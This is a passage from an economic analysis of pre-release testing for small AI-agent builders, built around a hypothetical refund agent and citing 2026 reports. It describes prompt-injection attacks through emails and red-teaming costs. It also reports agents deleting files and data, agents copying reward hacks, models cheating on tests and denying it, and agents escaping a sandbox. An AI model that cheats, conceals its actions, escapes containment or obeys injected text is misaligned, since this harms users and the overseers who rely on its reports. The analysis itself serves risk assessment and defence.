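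*Postrelease Testing and Software Release Policy for Enterprise-Level Systems* models custom-built software for large organisations and compares firms that keep testing after release with firms that stop at release. Those that keep testing should release earlier and with more undetected bugs, but their software fails less often in use and their total costs are lower.

These savings depend on someone doing the testing later. In a company of three, the same people would do that testing and answer new customers' questions. If support takes up all their time, the testing doesn't happen and the extra bugs from releasing early remain.

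A firm that releases early might hope that its customers will find the faults. *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting* (August and Niculescu, 2013) models a firm that stops looking for bugs at release and relies on its users' reports. In the model, bugs are found faster when there are more users. This suits a company like Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which was receiving 2.5 million crash reports a day in 2010.

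Twenty shops are a much weaker substitute for testers. Suppose each shop has a 1% chance per month of running into a particular fault and reporting it. Twenty shops then have an 18% chance of revealing the fault in a month, while two thousand would almost certainly reveal it. An agent that refunds the wrong person also doesn't crash, so it sends no automatic report, and somebody at the shop has to notice the mistake. However, August and Niculescu point out that an error costs a firm less if it is found while the firm has few users, which favours the small company.

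### Software that the seller runs

The refund agent is hosted software, or software as a service, meaning that it runs on computers the founders control and the shops use it over the internet. *Patching the Cloud* compares a vendor of hosted software with one whose customers install and run the product themselves. The hosted vendor bears a larger share of the cost of defects, which ought to make it more careful.

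In the model, the hosted vendor releases earlier and with more defects, patches a smaller proportion of them, and makes a larger profit. In the testing inequality, a higher L favours testing only if the cost of delay does not rise as well, and a vendor that earns more from hosted software probably loses more by launching it late.

The founders could therefore pay for more of the damage their agent does and still release it early. But the model does not isolate the effect of paying for damage, because hosting also changes other parts of the business. In the model, a remaining defect is not always a market failure, because repairs cost money. After patching, the hosted vendor may have fewer defects than would be best for society, even though it has more than the traditional vendor.

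### Being first

Writers on the economics of computer security give a different reason for haste. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson argued that perverse incentives are at least as much to blame for insecurity as technical shortcomings. Anderson and Moore apply this to release timing in *Information Security Economics*, calling the attitude of "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational in many markets.

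They begin with three features that tend to give software markets a dominant firm. The first copy of a program is expensive to make and later copies are almost free, so the largest seller has the lowest cost per customer. Many products become more useful as more people use them. Customers also find it hard to leave a product once their other software and habits depend on it. A firm that gets ahead is therefore likely to stay ahead, so an early lead is worth far more than the first few months' sales.

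Security suffers especially when the product is a platform, such as an operating system. To win the market, its owner needs other companies to write programs for it, and security restrictions make those programs harder to write. Anderson and Moore describe platform vendors that start with too little protection and add more once they dominate the market, partly to lock customers in.

The refund agent fits this account poorly. A shop gains little when another shop subscribes. A shop could also switch to a competing agent by rewriting a page or two of instructions and reconnecting its order system, although it might lose whatever the old agent had stored in memory. Serving another shop also costs money, because the company pays its model supplier for every email the agent handles. The founders may lose sales by being second, but they are unlikely to be shut out of the market permanently. The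 argument is stronger for an agent framework or a marketplace for agents, where users and outside developers attract one another.

Founders and investors may wrongly believe they are in a winner-takes-all race, and that belief would hurry them as much as a real race would. They would then be skipping tests because they had misestimated d.

### Damage that a patch cannot undo

A patch stops a fault from doing further damage, which helps a lot when the damage comes in small, repeated amounts. If the refund agent overpays by $40 five times a week and the founders fix it after two weeks, the fault has cost $400. But if the agent emails five thousand customers' addresses to a stranger even once, patching it afterward does not help those customers.

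Press reports from 2026 describe agents doing sudden damage. In *I broke something*, Fadilpašić (2026) reports that the coding agent Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season, destroying months of work. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) reports that the personal assistant Instinct cancelled one user's flight and ran up a $200 restaurant no-show fee. These are single incidents, some thinly sourced, and they don't show how often agents fail, but they do show that people may have little time to step in.

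Getting the money back can also be difficult. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the legal protections as murky when an agent makes a faulty purchase. Ordinary software can leak data or destroy files too, but an agent with a payment tool, unlike a word processor, can send payments on its first day.

In the cost equation, irreversible damage means a high w, which calls for a later release and longer testing. Such damage also weakens the assumption that all bugs are alike. Roy and Bagchi give every bug the same cost, but the refund agent might have thirty faults that cost $40 each and one that could close the company. The founders could then find most of the faults but miss the one that carries most of the risk.

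*Real Option AI* (2025), a theory of how often AI firms release new versions, distinguishes cheap, reversible patches from "pivots", which cost more and are harder to reverse. In the theory, debt affects when firms pivot but not when they release easily reversed patches. If the same holds for a small builder, a shortage of money will have little effect on when the builder changes the agent's wording, and much more effect on the decision to let the agent send payments.

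### Repairing a model's behaviour

The case for patching also assumes that repairs work, and there is some evidence that they do in conventional code. *Software Security Economics* examined repairs to vulnerabilities in three applications and found that developers had to fix most of the vulnerabilities only once.

Some agent faults are of this kind. If the refund tool accepts negative amounts, a programmer can add a check and run a test that confirms it works. Faults in the model's judgement are harder to repair because the founders cannot edit the supplier's model. Suppose the agent refuses legitimate claims from people whose partner placed the order. The founders can add an instruction to accept such claims, but it may also lead the agent to accept a claim from a thief who says he is the customer's husband.

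Roy and Bagchi begin by assuming that repairing one bug creates no others, and they relax this assumption only partly. It is doubtful for changes to an agent's instructions. Because such a change may create new bugs, each repair needs another round of evaluations, which makes it slower and more expensive. Nobody appears to have measured how often a repair to an agent's instructions holds, compared with a repair to code.

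The founders can sometimes avoid the problem with a repair in code. If they can't stop the agent from accepting false claims of a manager's approval, they can lower the amount it may refund without a person's agreement. The agent will still accept the false claims, but each mistake will cost less.

### Switching a hosted agent off

Hosting gives agent builders an advantage over older software companies. A vendor of hosted software updates every customer at once, as SC Magazine's *It's time to embrace (and prepare for) the shift to the cloud* notes, whereas a patch for software that customers run themselves protects only those who install it. The founders could withdraw the refund tool from all twenty shops within minutes and leave the agent drafting replies for staff to send. Builders who publish an agent's code for other people to run can't do this.

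The off switch helps only after somebody notices the fault. Suppose a thief finds a working prompt injection on a Friday evening and the founders return on Monday morning. At 1,000 emails a month, the agent will have handled about 90 in between. If the software caps each email at one refund of $100, the company could lose at most about $9,000 in refunds, which it might survive. Without a cap, a single email could cost more than that. The cap would not prevent a data leak, though. If the agent can look up any customer's address, the thief could have the whole list by Friday night, and switching the agent off on Monday would not undo the leak.

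## What testing costs a builder with few users

An off switch helps only once somebody has noticed a fault, so the founders still have reason to look for faults before release. The cost of testing is mostly fixed, so builders with few customers pay more per customer. A hypothetical $20,000 set of tests would cost $100 per customer for a builder with 200 customers and one cent per customer for a builder with two million. The actual cost depends mostly on whether software or people do the testing. Software can run thousands of tests for a few hundred dollars, but human testers are expensive.

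### Running an agent through a set of tasks

Each step an agent takes during an evaluation costs money, because the builder pays the model supplier for the text the model reads and writes. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists the cost in June 2026 of running an agent once through each of five public benchmarks with three leading models. The costs range from $64 to $2,270 per benchmark. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, cost $715 to $935, or less than $2 per task.

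The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public project that compares agents under standard conditions, paid a similar rate. It spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts, an average of $1.84 each, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Testing on customer service tasks can be much cheaper. Running one agent through a set of airline service tasks cost between $0.31 and $180, depending on the model and the software around it.

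The refund company would pay about $92 to run its agent once through 50 test emails, at $1.84 an attempt. Shi and colleagues note that a team may repeat its benchmarks dozens of times while adjusting an agent. Thirty passes would cost about $2,800, which the founders could afford.

Researchers have found ways to run public benchmarks with less computation, but these don't help the founders much. EarlyEval stops a run once the outcome is predictable, which saves 13% to 26% of the steps. It learns to predict outcomes from other agents' recorded runs on the same benchmark, and Shi and colleagues collected more than 21,000 of these. The refund company has no such recordings, because nobody else has run an agent on its test emails. The method also excludes recorded runs of fewer than ten steps, and the refund agent may finish a case in four.

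The founders could download a public benchmark for free, but the airline tasks don't test a shop's refund policy, and Hugging Face reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the original version. The founders therefore have to write their own cases, decide the right answer to each, and read the records when the agent gets one wrong. The company is losing $40,000 a month, so if all three spend a week only on this, it costs about $9,200, a hundred times the price of one pass through the emails.

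### Paying for an attack

Netguru's *AI Security Testing Costs Overview* gives prices for automated red-teaming. The software consultancy used Promptfoo, a free open-source tool, to attack its own AI sales agent, Omega. Promptfoo uses models to write the attacks and judge the agent's responses. A set of 10,500 attack attempts based on OWASP's list of risks for agents took a little over two hours and cost about $525. The broadest set cost about $1,239, and reduced versions of five sets cost between $61 and $127.

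These figures are estimates. Netguru assumed that each attempt uses 5,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that suppliers charge for, at $10 per million. At 20,000 tokens per attempt, the $525 would become $2,100. Netguru also warns that results vary between runs, that some of the faults found may have little practical importance, and that interpreting them takes security experience, which none of the three founders has.

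Human specialists charge by the day. Penetration testers, who try to break into a system with its owner's permission, charge £1,200 a day for a standard test and £1,600 for an AI test, according to a rate card in Digital Marketplace's *G Cloud 14* (2026), a British government catalogue. In the same catalogue, Razorthorn's *AI Red Teaming* costs £950 to £1,250 a day, so five days would cost at least £4,750. Faculty, an AI company, charges £700 to £3,000 a day for a safety service that includes red-teaming. The security firm TrustedSec quotes $40,000 to $80,000 for a red-team assessment, but that price is for a company of 100 to 1,000 employees and is a poor guide to the price of testing one agent.

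Some companies now sell penetration tests that AI agents carry out. Aikido charges $4,000 to test a single application, and nothing if the test finds no flaw. XBOW launched an on-demand test with prices from $4,000, but withdrew the Lightspeed version in July 2026. Such a test might reveal that one shop can read another's orders, but it may not check whether the model obeys an instruction hidden in an email as white text.

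| Test | Price | Per shop, with 20 shops | Per shop, with 2,000 shops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated attacks on the agent (Netguru) | about $525 | $26 | $0.26 |
| AI-run penetration test (Aikido) | $4,000 | $200 | $2 |
| Five days of AI penetration testing by people (Digital Marketplace) | £8,000 | £400 | £4 |

The refund company has $240,000 in the bank and could easily pay for the automated attacks. Price is therefore a weak explanation for why adversarial tests are so rare. Reviewers found them in only 8 of 157 popular open-source agent projects. Time is probably a bigger obstacle, because somebody has to connect the tool to the agent, sort real faults from false alarms and fix the real ones. A builder who expects other people to bear the harm may not think even $525 is worth spending. Lack of money better explains why a small builder would do without human testers.

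### What a clean result proves

Suppose the agent handles 300 realistic test emails without a mistake. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. For 300 runs the limit is 1%, which would still allow ten mistakes in a month of 1,000 emails.

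Lower limits quickly become expensive to prove. To show that the agent fails less than once in 10,000 emails, the founders would need 30,000 clean runs. At $1.84 each, these would cost about $55,000, not counting the cost of checking the results. One failure among the 300 runs would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. If the founders then fixed the fault, they would need 300 new clean runs to support the 1% claim, because the agent would have changed.

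The rule also assumes that the runs are independent and that the test emails resemble those customers will send. Running 50 emails six times each produces 300 runs but covers only 50 situations. The builder learns how consistently the agent handles those 50, but little about how it would handle a parcel delivered to a neighbour if none of the emails mentions that problem. Repetition is still worth paying for, because agents are less consistent than a single score suggests. Hugging Face cites a customer-service benchmark on which success fell from 60% on one run to 25% when the agent had to succeed in all eight. Repeating the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's full set of evaluations eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

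After release, a rare fault appears sooner if the agent has more users. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs appears about every 100 days if an agent runs 100 times a day, and about every 14 minutes if it runs a million times a day. The refund company, with 1,000 emails a month, would wait ten months on average to see the fault. Its money lasts six months, so it has a 55% chance of closing without seeing it.

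A rare fault does less total harm when a builder has few users, which is partly a reason not to worry about limited testing. If a fault causes one failure in every 10,000 runs and each failure costs $500, a builder with 100 runs a day loses about $1,800 a year, so spending $20,000 to look for the fault would make little sense. A builder with a million runs a day loses about $18 million a year. For rare and minor faults, a small builder who tests less than a large one may be making the right decision for everybody. This reasoning doesn't hold when one failure can expose a whole customer list.

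It also leaves out the combined damage from many small builders. Suppose 10,000 of them each run their agents 100 times a day, and all the agents have the same fault. Together they produce 100 failures a day, the same number as the large builder. But each small builder sees only about one failure every 100 days, and may dismiss it as bad luck.

### Relying on users to find faults

A builder could try to avoid the cost of testing by letting users find the faults. August and Niculescu describe when this works. In their model, the firm finds bugs before release at a rate λ_f for each bug that remains. At release it stops looking, and the rate becomes

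λ = α × N × λ_u

Here N is the number of users, α is the share of them who send reports, and λ_u is the rate at which one reporting user finds a given bug. N is zero at release, so the search for bugs stops and resumes only as customers arrive.

As an invented example, suppose the founders' own testing finds bugs at a rate of 0.5 a month, a quarter of users send reports, and each user who reports finds bugs at a rate of 0.01 a month. It would then take 200 users to match the founders' testing. Twenty shops would find bugs at a tenth of the founders' rate.

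Faults also make it harder to get more users. August and Niculescu assume that people adopt a product more slowly when it has more bugs, and that nobody adopts it below some level of quality. A small builder therefore needs users to find the faults, but has to fix enough of them to attract those users. A company that already has many customers can offer a new agent to some of them and receive useful reports within days.

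More reports don't always justify an earlier release, because handling them costs money. August and Niculescu show that a firm should release later as more of its users send reports if two conditions hold. Its users must find few bugs compared with its own testers, and handling a report must be expensive relative to the goodwill lost to bugs. With twenty shops, the refund company probably meets the first condition, but it meets the second only if its customers are forgiving. When lost goodwill is the larger cost, more reporting favours an earlier release, as long as handling the reports isn't too expensive.

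A beta test, in which prospective customers try the product before its release, can supply reports sooner. In the model, the firm loses no significant goodwill from the test because the product isn't yet on sale. That assumption suits a game or a word processor better than an agent, because any mistaken emails an agent sends during a trial still reach their recipients.

The model doesn't clearly favour a long beta test for small firms either. As the number of testers grows, a firm with mature development methods that can handle bug reports cheaply should delay its release to learn more from them, but a firm for which handling reports is expensive should release earlier. August and Niculescu find that the case for releasing earlier applies more widely to firms with less mature methods, because their products start with more bugs and produce more reports.

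Users also leave many errors unreported. *Examining User Involvement in Continuous Software Development* surveyed 308 people about the windows that ask them to send a report after a program crashes. Among people who rarely saw such a window, 19% said they sent the report very frequently or always, compared with 80% of those who saw it all the time. The respondents were mostly young, and crash windows are an old technology, but the pattern suggests that faults may go unreported more often when a product is fairly reliable. The paper also warns that error reporting can encourage companies to test less thoroughly.

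No crash message appears when an agent issues a wrong refund, and a shopper whose address it reveals may never find out which company to complain to.

### One flaw against a million

The statistics so far apply only to accidental failures. A thief doesn't send the agent a random sample of ordinary mail, so 300 clean runs on ordinary mail put no limit on how often a deliberate attack will succeed. The thief may find a sentence that works every time, even if the agent treats honest customers well. Even an attack that works only 1% of the time has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 emails, which cost almost nothing to send.

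Automated red-teaming has a similar limitation. Even if the agent resisted all 10,500 attempts in a Promptfoo run, the founders would know little about the kinds of attack the tool doesn't generate.

In 2001 Anderson used a simple calculation to show why defenders are at a disadvantage even with far more resources. He imagined a large product, such as Windows 2000, with a million bugs, each taking a tester an average of a billion hours to find. An attacker with a day job tests for 1,000 hours a year. The defender has the source code, dozens of experts and help from allied governments, and tests for 10 million hours a year.

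After a year the attacker has found one bug, while the defender has done ten thousand times as much work and found 100,000, by Anderson's count. But those are only a tenth of all the bugs, so there is a 90% chance that the defender has missed the attacker's bug and left the attacker a way in.

Anderson's figures contain an error, and correcting it strengthens his point. On his assumptions, 10,000,000 hours of testing would find about 10,000 bugs, not 100,000, so the defender would have only a 1% chance of having found the attacker's bug. The defender would need about 100,000,000 hours for a 10% chance.

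Anderson considers three ways the defender might overcome this disadvantage. Perhaps only 1% of the bugs affect security, but then the attacker needs just 100 helpers, which is still a small effort compared with the defender's. A single repair might remove many bugs, as when a new compiler (the program that turns source code into runnable software) eliminates a class of memory errors. Or the builder can make the part that matters for security small enough to check completely. Anderson thought platform companies were unlikely to do this, because strict security would make work harder for the outside developers they wanted to attract.

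The refund company has no outside developers to please, and its own code is tiny compared with the 35 million lines of Windows 2000. The founders can write the $100 limit, the check on who placed the order and the ban on repeat refunds in a few dozen lines, and test those lines thoroughly. They can't test the model as thoroughly, because nobody can list all the sentences that might mislead it. For a builder with little money, the best use of testing hours is probably to check that this code still enforces the limits when the model is fooled.

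### Cheaper testing and cheaper attacks

By 2026 AI had made it much cheaper for both builders and attackers to search software for bugs. Anderson's calculation, with the slip corrected, can be extended to show what happens if both sides increase their search hours by the same factor and the builder fixes every bug it finds.

| Growth in both sides' hours | Bugs the attacker finds | Share of all bugs the defender finds | Attacker's bugs that the defender missed |
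|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 10 times | 10 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 times | 100 | 63% | 37 |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 | almost 100% | fewer than 0.1 |

A moderate fall in the cost of searching for bugs helps the attacker, who now has nine or 37 ways in instead of one, but a very large fall helps the defender because the bugs run out. A small builder may never reach that point. Anderson's defender starts with 10,000 times the attacker's hours, whereas three founders may spend less time testing their agent than a determined thief does.

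Fixing flaws also takes longer than finding them. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that the number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities passed 100,000 on November 13, 2026, more than double the total for all of 2025. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to repair flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had found. Hendrix and Faler also describe outages at Microsoft, Apple and other organisations that suggest the rush to patch is breaking things. A cheap scan can therefore leave a three-person company with a long list of repairs and nobody to make them.

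The scanners have become better at finding the flaws that matter to a builder like the refund company. Anthropic's *Claude Code Security* explains that older tools compare code with known patterns, so they catch an exposed password but often miss a flaw in the program's logic. A refund tool that lets one customer claim for another's order has this kind of flaw. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reports that its scanner found a critical flaw in how OpenAI's own systems keep customers' accounts separate. OpenAI had this flaw despite having its own security team, so a small builder's code may have a similar one.

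Access has been uneven. Anthropic first offered its tool to business customers, with faster access for open-source maintainers, and later opened a public beta. OpenAI's scanner was free for its first month to several kinds of paying customers, including small businesses with a Business subscription, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI joins the race in AI-assisted code security*. *OpenAI Open-Sourced Its Security Scanner* reports that anyone can now read the scanner's instructions but still needs OpenAI's permission to run a scan.

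Attackers gain from the same progress. Anthropic warns in *Claude Security is now in public beta* that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack. Builders who test on a tight budget can also underestimate what an attacker's AI can do. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites March 2026 results suggesting that tests with modest computing limits understate how well models perform at hacking tasks. If the founders spend $100 on automated attacks and find no flaws, a thief who spends $5,000 may still find one.

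Small builders may lose most from cheaper attacks, because until now few people have bothered to attack them. Suppose a thief could take $2,000 from the refund company before anyone noticed. A skilled hacker who could earn $5,000 in a week elsewhere wouldn't spend that week on the theft, but it would be worth $50 of computing. The company's agent would be no weaker than before, but its obscurity would no longer protect it. To know how far this has gone, researchers would need to measure the cost of a successful attack. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) takes this approach, giving AI agents a budget in money and recording the cost of each task they solve in attack and defence.

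In the testing inequality from the previous section, cheap tools lower c, the price of the tests. They can also shorten the delay, since an automated run takes only hours. Cheaper attacks raise p0, the chance of a serious failure without testing. Both changes make testing more attractive, but much less so to a builder who wouldn't pay for the failure.

### How firms have responded

Companies have begun to buy AI-driven tests. The Hacker News' *Quality Isn’t The Main Worry About AI Pentesting* (2026) covers a survey of 500 leaders by the security company Intruder, in which 55% reported using AI penetration testing and 96% lacked sufficient test coverage. Intruder sells security testing, so it benefits from a high second figure. The Information's *AI Threats Are Reshaping Where Companies Spend Their Cybersecurity Budgets* describes large companies that have sharply raised planned spending on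 AI that detects vulnerabilities.

Evidence about small firms is mostly anecdotal, and in two of the anecdotes the firm tested to satisfy an outsider. A security adviser at BloomPath, one of XBOW's customers, says XBOW's AI-run test sped up preparations for SOC 2, a standard security audit. XBOW chose the testimonial, so it is weak evidence of the test's quality, but it does show why the customer wanted the test. A founder writes on XBOW's blog that his earlier company, Semmle, got its first request for a penetration test from a buyer's purchasing department just as a major sale was about to close. The calls and scheduling that followed delayed the deal while the product kept changing.

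The Information's *‘Nobody’s Ready’* reports that the head of Atomicwork, a business software startup, told about 30 engineers to drop everything and prioritize cybersecurity after a series of security incidents in the previous 48 hours. A week of that would add up to about 150 working days. If the refund company's three founders stopped all their other work for a week, they would manage 15, and nobody would be left to answer the shops.

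## What builders inherit from their model supplier

Three founders can do far less testing in a week than the supplier has already done on the model inside their agent. The supplier pays for its tests once and spreads the cost over all its customers. In a hypothetical case where it spent $50 million testing a model that a million businesses used, each business's share would be $50, which is less than the founders would pay for an hour of a specialist's time.

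Outsiders also test the models. The security company Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to break them. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a website that publishes the company's test results, reports 19 contests since September 2024, covering 147 models and 8.5 million conversations. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that a new version of the contest offers $300,000 in prизes. That is more than the $240,000 the refund company has in the bank.

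The founders are partly justified in testing less because their supplier tests a lot. In the earlier example, testing cut the chance of a serious failure from 10% to 4% and was worth $30,000 to them. Suppose a better model lowers that chance to 6% even if the founders don't test, and testing would still bring it down to 4%. Their tests are then worth only $10,000 (0.02 × $500,000).

This holds only if the supplier has removed faults that the founders' own tests would have caught. If it has removed faults that those tests would have missed, the chance of failure falls by four points whether or not the founders test, from 10% to 6% without testing and from 4% to zero with it. Testing still lowers the chance of failure by six points, so it is still worth $30,000.

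### What carries over to the refund agent

The agent inherits most of the model's refusals. If a shopper asks it to write a threatening letter to a courier, it will probably decline, even though the founders' instructions don't mention threats. It also inherits the model's general reading ability, so it can recognise, for example, that "it never turned up" is a complaint about delivery.

Builders also inherit some of the model's resistance to attack, but that resistance is weaker against the kind of attack that most threatens the refund agent. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's results for one of its models. The model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, in which the user openly tries to override the builder's instructions, but 97.13% of indirect attacks, which are hidden in material the agent reads. If each attempt were independent and as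 strong as those in the test, a thief who sent 24 emails would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attackers may also succeed more often than those in a test. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test in which all 720 attempts against Anthropic's Claude Code failed, and a researcher's later attack that worked 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample.

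### What the supplier cannot test

The supplier has never seen the refund company's payment system or the permissions the founders gave their agent. If the refund tool pays twice when the payment service is slow, customers will get double refunds even if the model makes no mistakes. The model can also make a sound decision based on incorrect information, for example when the lookup tool returns another customer's order.

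The founders are also responsible for stored data. If they keep all the shops' emails in one memory and the software retrieves whichever messages look most relevant, the model may answer one customer with details from another's complaint. The model cannot detect that the text came from the wrong file.

Actions that are harmless on their own can cause harm when combined or done in the wrong order. An agent may need to look up addresses and send emails, but it must not email one customer's address to another. Likewise, it must check a customer's identity before paying a refund. A supplier can train a model to be careful in general, but the founders have to write these rules into their software and test them.

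The AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 prominent agents at the end of 2025, concludes that evaluating the model alone is not enough because an agent's risks depend on its tools, its autonomy and its setting. It also finds that no single entity in the chain from model supplier to agent builder to the business using the agent is clearly responsible. The refund company could blame the model for a leaked address, the supplier could blame the permissions the founders gave the agent, and both could blame the shop for switching off human approval.

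A model with a good record can also behave badly when a builder combines several agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Vaid ran 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The experiments used six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat cheated too. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected.

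The founders might run into this if they added a second agent that learned from the first one's closed cases. Suppose the first had closed awkward tickets by marking parcels as delivered without checking. The second could learn to do the same, even if a reviewer had flagged those cases as mistakes. Vaid's results suggest that deleting bad cases from the shared record would be safer than labelling them. The supplier would not have tested this arrangement, because the founders invented it.

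### How much models differ

Founders who can't change a supplier's model can still choose which model to use. Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, covers 17 benchmarks, including one that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes this benchmark, which has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated working environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one example, an agent told to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and did not report it.

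Among the 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. Small differences among those seven mean little, because 25 scenarios give imprecise estimates. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the highest and lowest rates is far too wide to be explained by this imprecision.

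These rates don't predict how often the refund agent would misbehave. The scenarios give agents chances to cheat that they may not get when answering a routine email about a lost parcel, and Gray Swan did not use the founders' tools or instructions.

A different test would also rank the models differently. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection. The founders' agent reads email from strangers, so they could reasonably care more about that result than about cheating. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers, which gives it a commercial interest in good relations with some of the companies it ranks.

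A place near the top isn't a guarantee either. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped the isolated system meant to contain them and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five leading models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked. The founders therefore can't rely on asking their agent whether it cheated.

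The founders can improve their model's behaviour somewhat through their instructions. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With no warning against cheating, the models cheated in 33.0% of runs, for example by searching the internet for published solutions. Strict instructions that listed the forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure cut this to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and four cheated more when warned. A sentence forbidding shortcuts is easy to add, but the founders would have to test it on their own model to know whether it helps.

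### Whether low prices push builders towards worse models

If better-behaved models cost more, a builder short of money might choose a worse-behaved one, and a price war with a rival would add to the pressure to do so. Suppliers charge by the token, at a higher rate for a model's output than for its input. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* and SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) list prices for four of the models that Gray Swan tested.

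The table shows monthly bills assuming the refund agent reads 20,000 tokens and writes 2,000 for each email, and handles either 1,000 emails a month for 20 shops or 100,000 for 2,000 shops.

| Model | Price per million tokens, read / written | Monthly bill, 20 shops | Monthly bill, 2,000 shops | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 / $3.75 | $22.50 | $2,250 | 62.8% |
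| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50 / $7.50 | $45 | $4,500 | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | $2 / $6 | $52 | $5,200 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3 / $15 | $90 | $9,000 | 8.0% |

Google's three models fit the worry, since the cheaper ones cheat more. Grok 4.7 doesn't, because on these assumptions it would cost the founders slightly more than Gemini 4 Hydrogen, yet it cheated nearly three times as often. SpaceXAI advertises Grok 4.7 as having its "best-calibrated safeguards to date", but safeguards against harmful requests are different from honest work on ordinary ones.

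OpenAI's models also give little reason to worry that cheaper models cheat more. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the efficient one for everyday work. Sol cheated in 1.1% of runs, only slightly more than Astra's 0.8%. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026), OpenAI also cut Astra's price when it launched the two, so the model with the lowest rate of cheating became cheaper.

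How and when a supplier trained a model may matter more than its price. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, compared with 4.1% for the newer Opus 5.5. A builder who stays with an old model to avoid repeating tests may therefore also keep its worse behaviour.

Google's introductory price for Gemini 3.8 Flash doubles on January 1, 2027, to match the price of Gemini 4 Hydrogen. After that, builders will save nothing per token by choosing Flash, which cheated more than three times as often. Builders whose agents already run on Flash might still stay with it, because switching means another round of evaluations.

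Franzen (2026), in *Grok 4.7 pairs coding gains with the same affordable pricing*, points out that a model with a lower price per token can cost more per finished job if it uses many more tokens. The founders would need to run the same 50 test emails through each model and compare the bills, which they could do while checking the answers.

A builder as small as the refund company would save too little with a cheaper model to justify accepting bad behaviour. Moving from the cheapest model in the table to the most expensive would add $67.50 a month to losses of $40,000. Even at the $10 and $50 that SpaceXAI lists for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the monthly bill would be only $300. With 2,000 shops, the same move would cost the builder $6,750 a month, and a rival using the cheaper model could charge less. The pressure to choose a cheaper model therefore grows with the number of users, whereas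 the burden of testing per customer is heaviest when there are few.

The exceptions are small builders whose agents process a lot of text. A coding agent that works for hours may read millions of tokens on a single job, and a hobbyist who gives the agent away has no revenue to pay for them.

### Usage rules and the power to cut off access

Suppliers also put some pressure on builders to behave. Their usage rules typically forbid fraud, spam and malicious software, and their terms let them suspend a customer who breaks the rules. A suspension would stop the refund company's agent in all twenty shops at once, and the founders would have to adapt it to another supplier's model and test it again.

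But these rules mainly address what a builder uses the model for, and an untested refund agent has a legitimate purpose. The supplier also sees only the text that passes through its model. It might notice an account sending thousands of identical sales pitches, but an email that gives a customer's address to the wrong person looks much like a correct one. And a builder that pays $300 a month or less brings in too little for the supplier to have staff examine its agent's permissions.

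The threat of suspension encourages testing by raising L, the cost of a failure to the builder in the testing inequality. Suppose a suspension would cost the founders $50,000, and skipping the tests would make one more likely by one percentage point. The threat would then add $500 to the value of testing, but the tests cost $15,000. Skipping them would have to raise the chance of suspension by 30 percentage points for the threat alone to justify testing.

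How close suppliers come to that depends on how often they suspend small builders for carelessness. A useful count would separate accounts by size and reason, because the total number of suspended accounts could consist largely of spammers and thieves. It would also include builders who received a warning and fixed the problem.

Safeguards inside the model work without anyone having to notice a violation, and they apply equally to a builder with twenty customers and one with two million. They can also get in the way of testing. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 with stricter cybersecurity safeguards, which the company said might constrain some vulnerability research and security testing. A founder's request to attack the company's own refund tool may look much like a thief's. If the model refuses, a large firm can more easily hire people to run the test, while the refund company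 would have to find another tool or go without the test.

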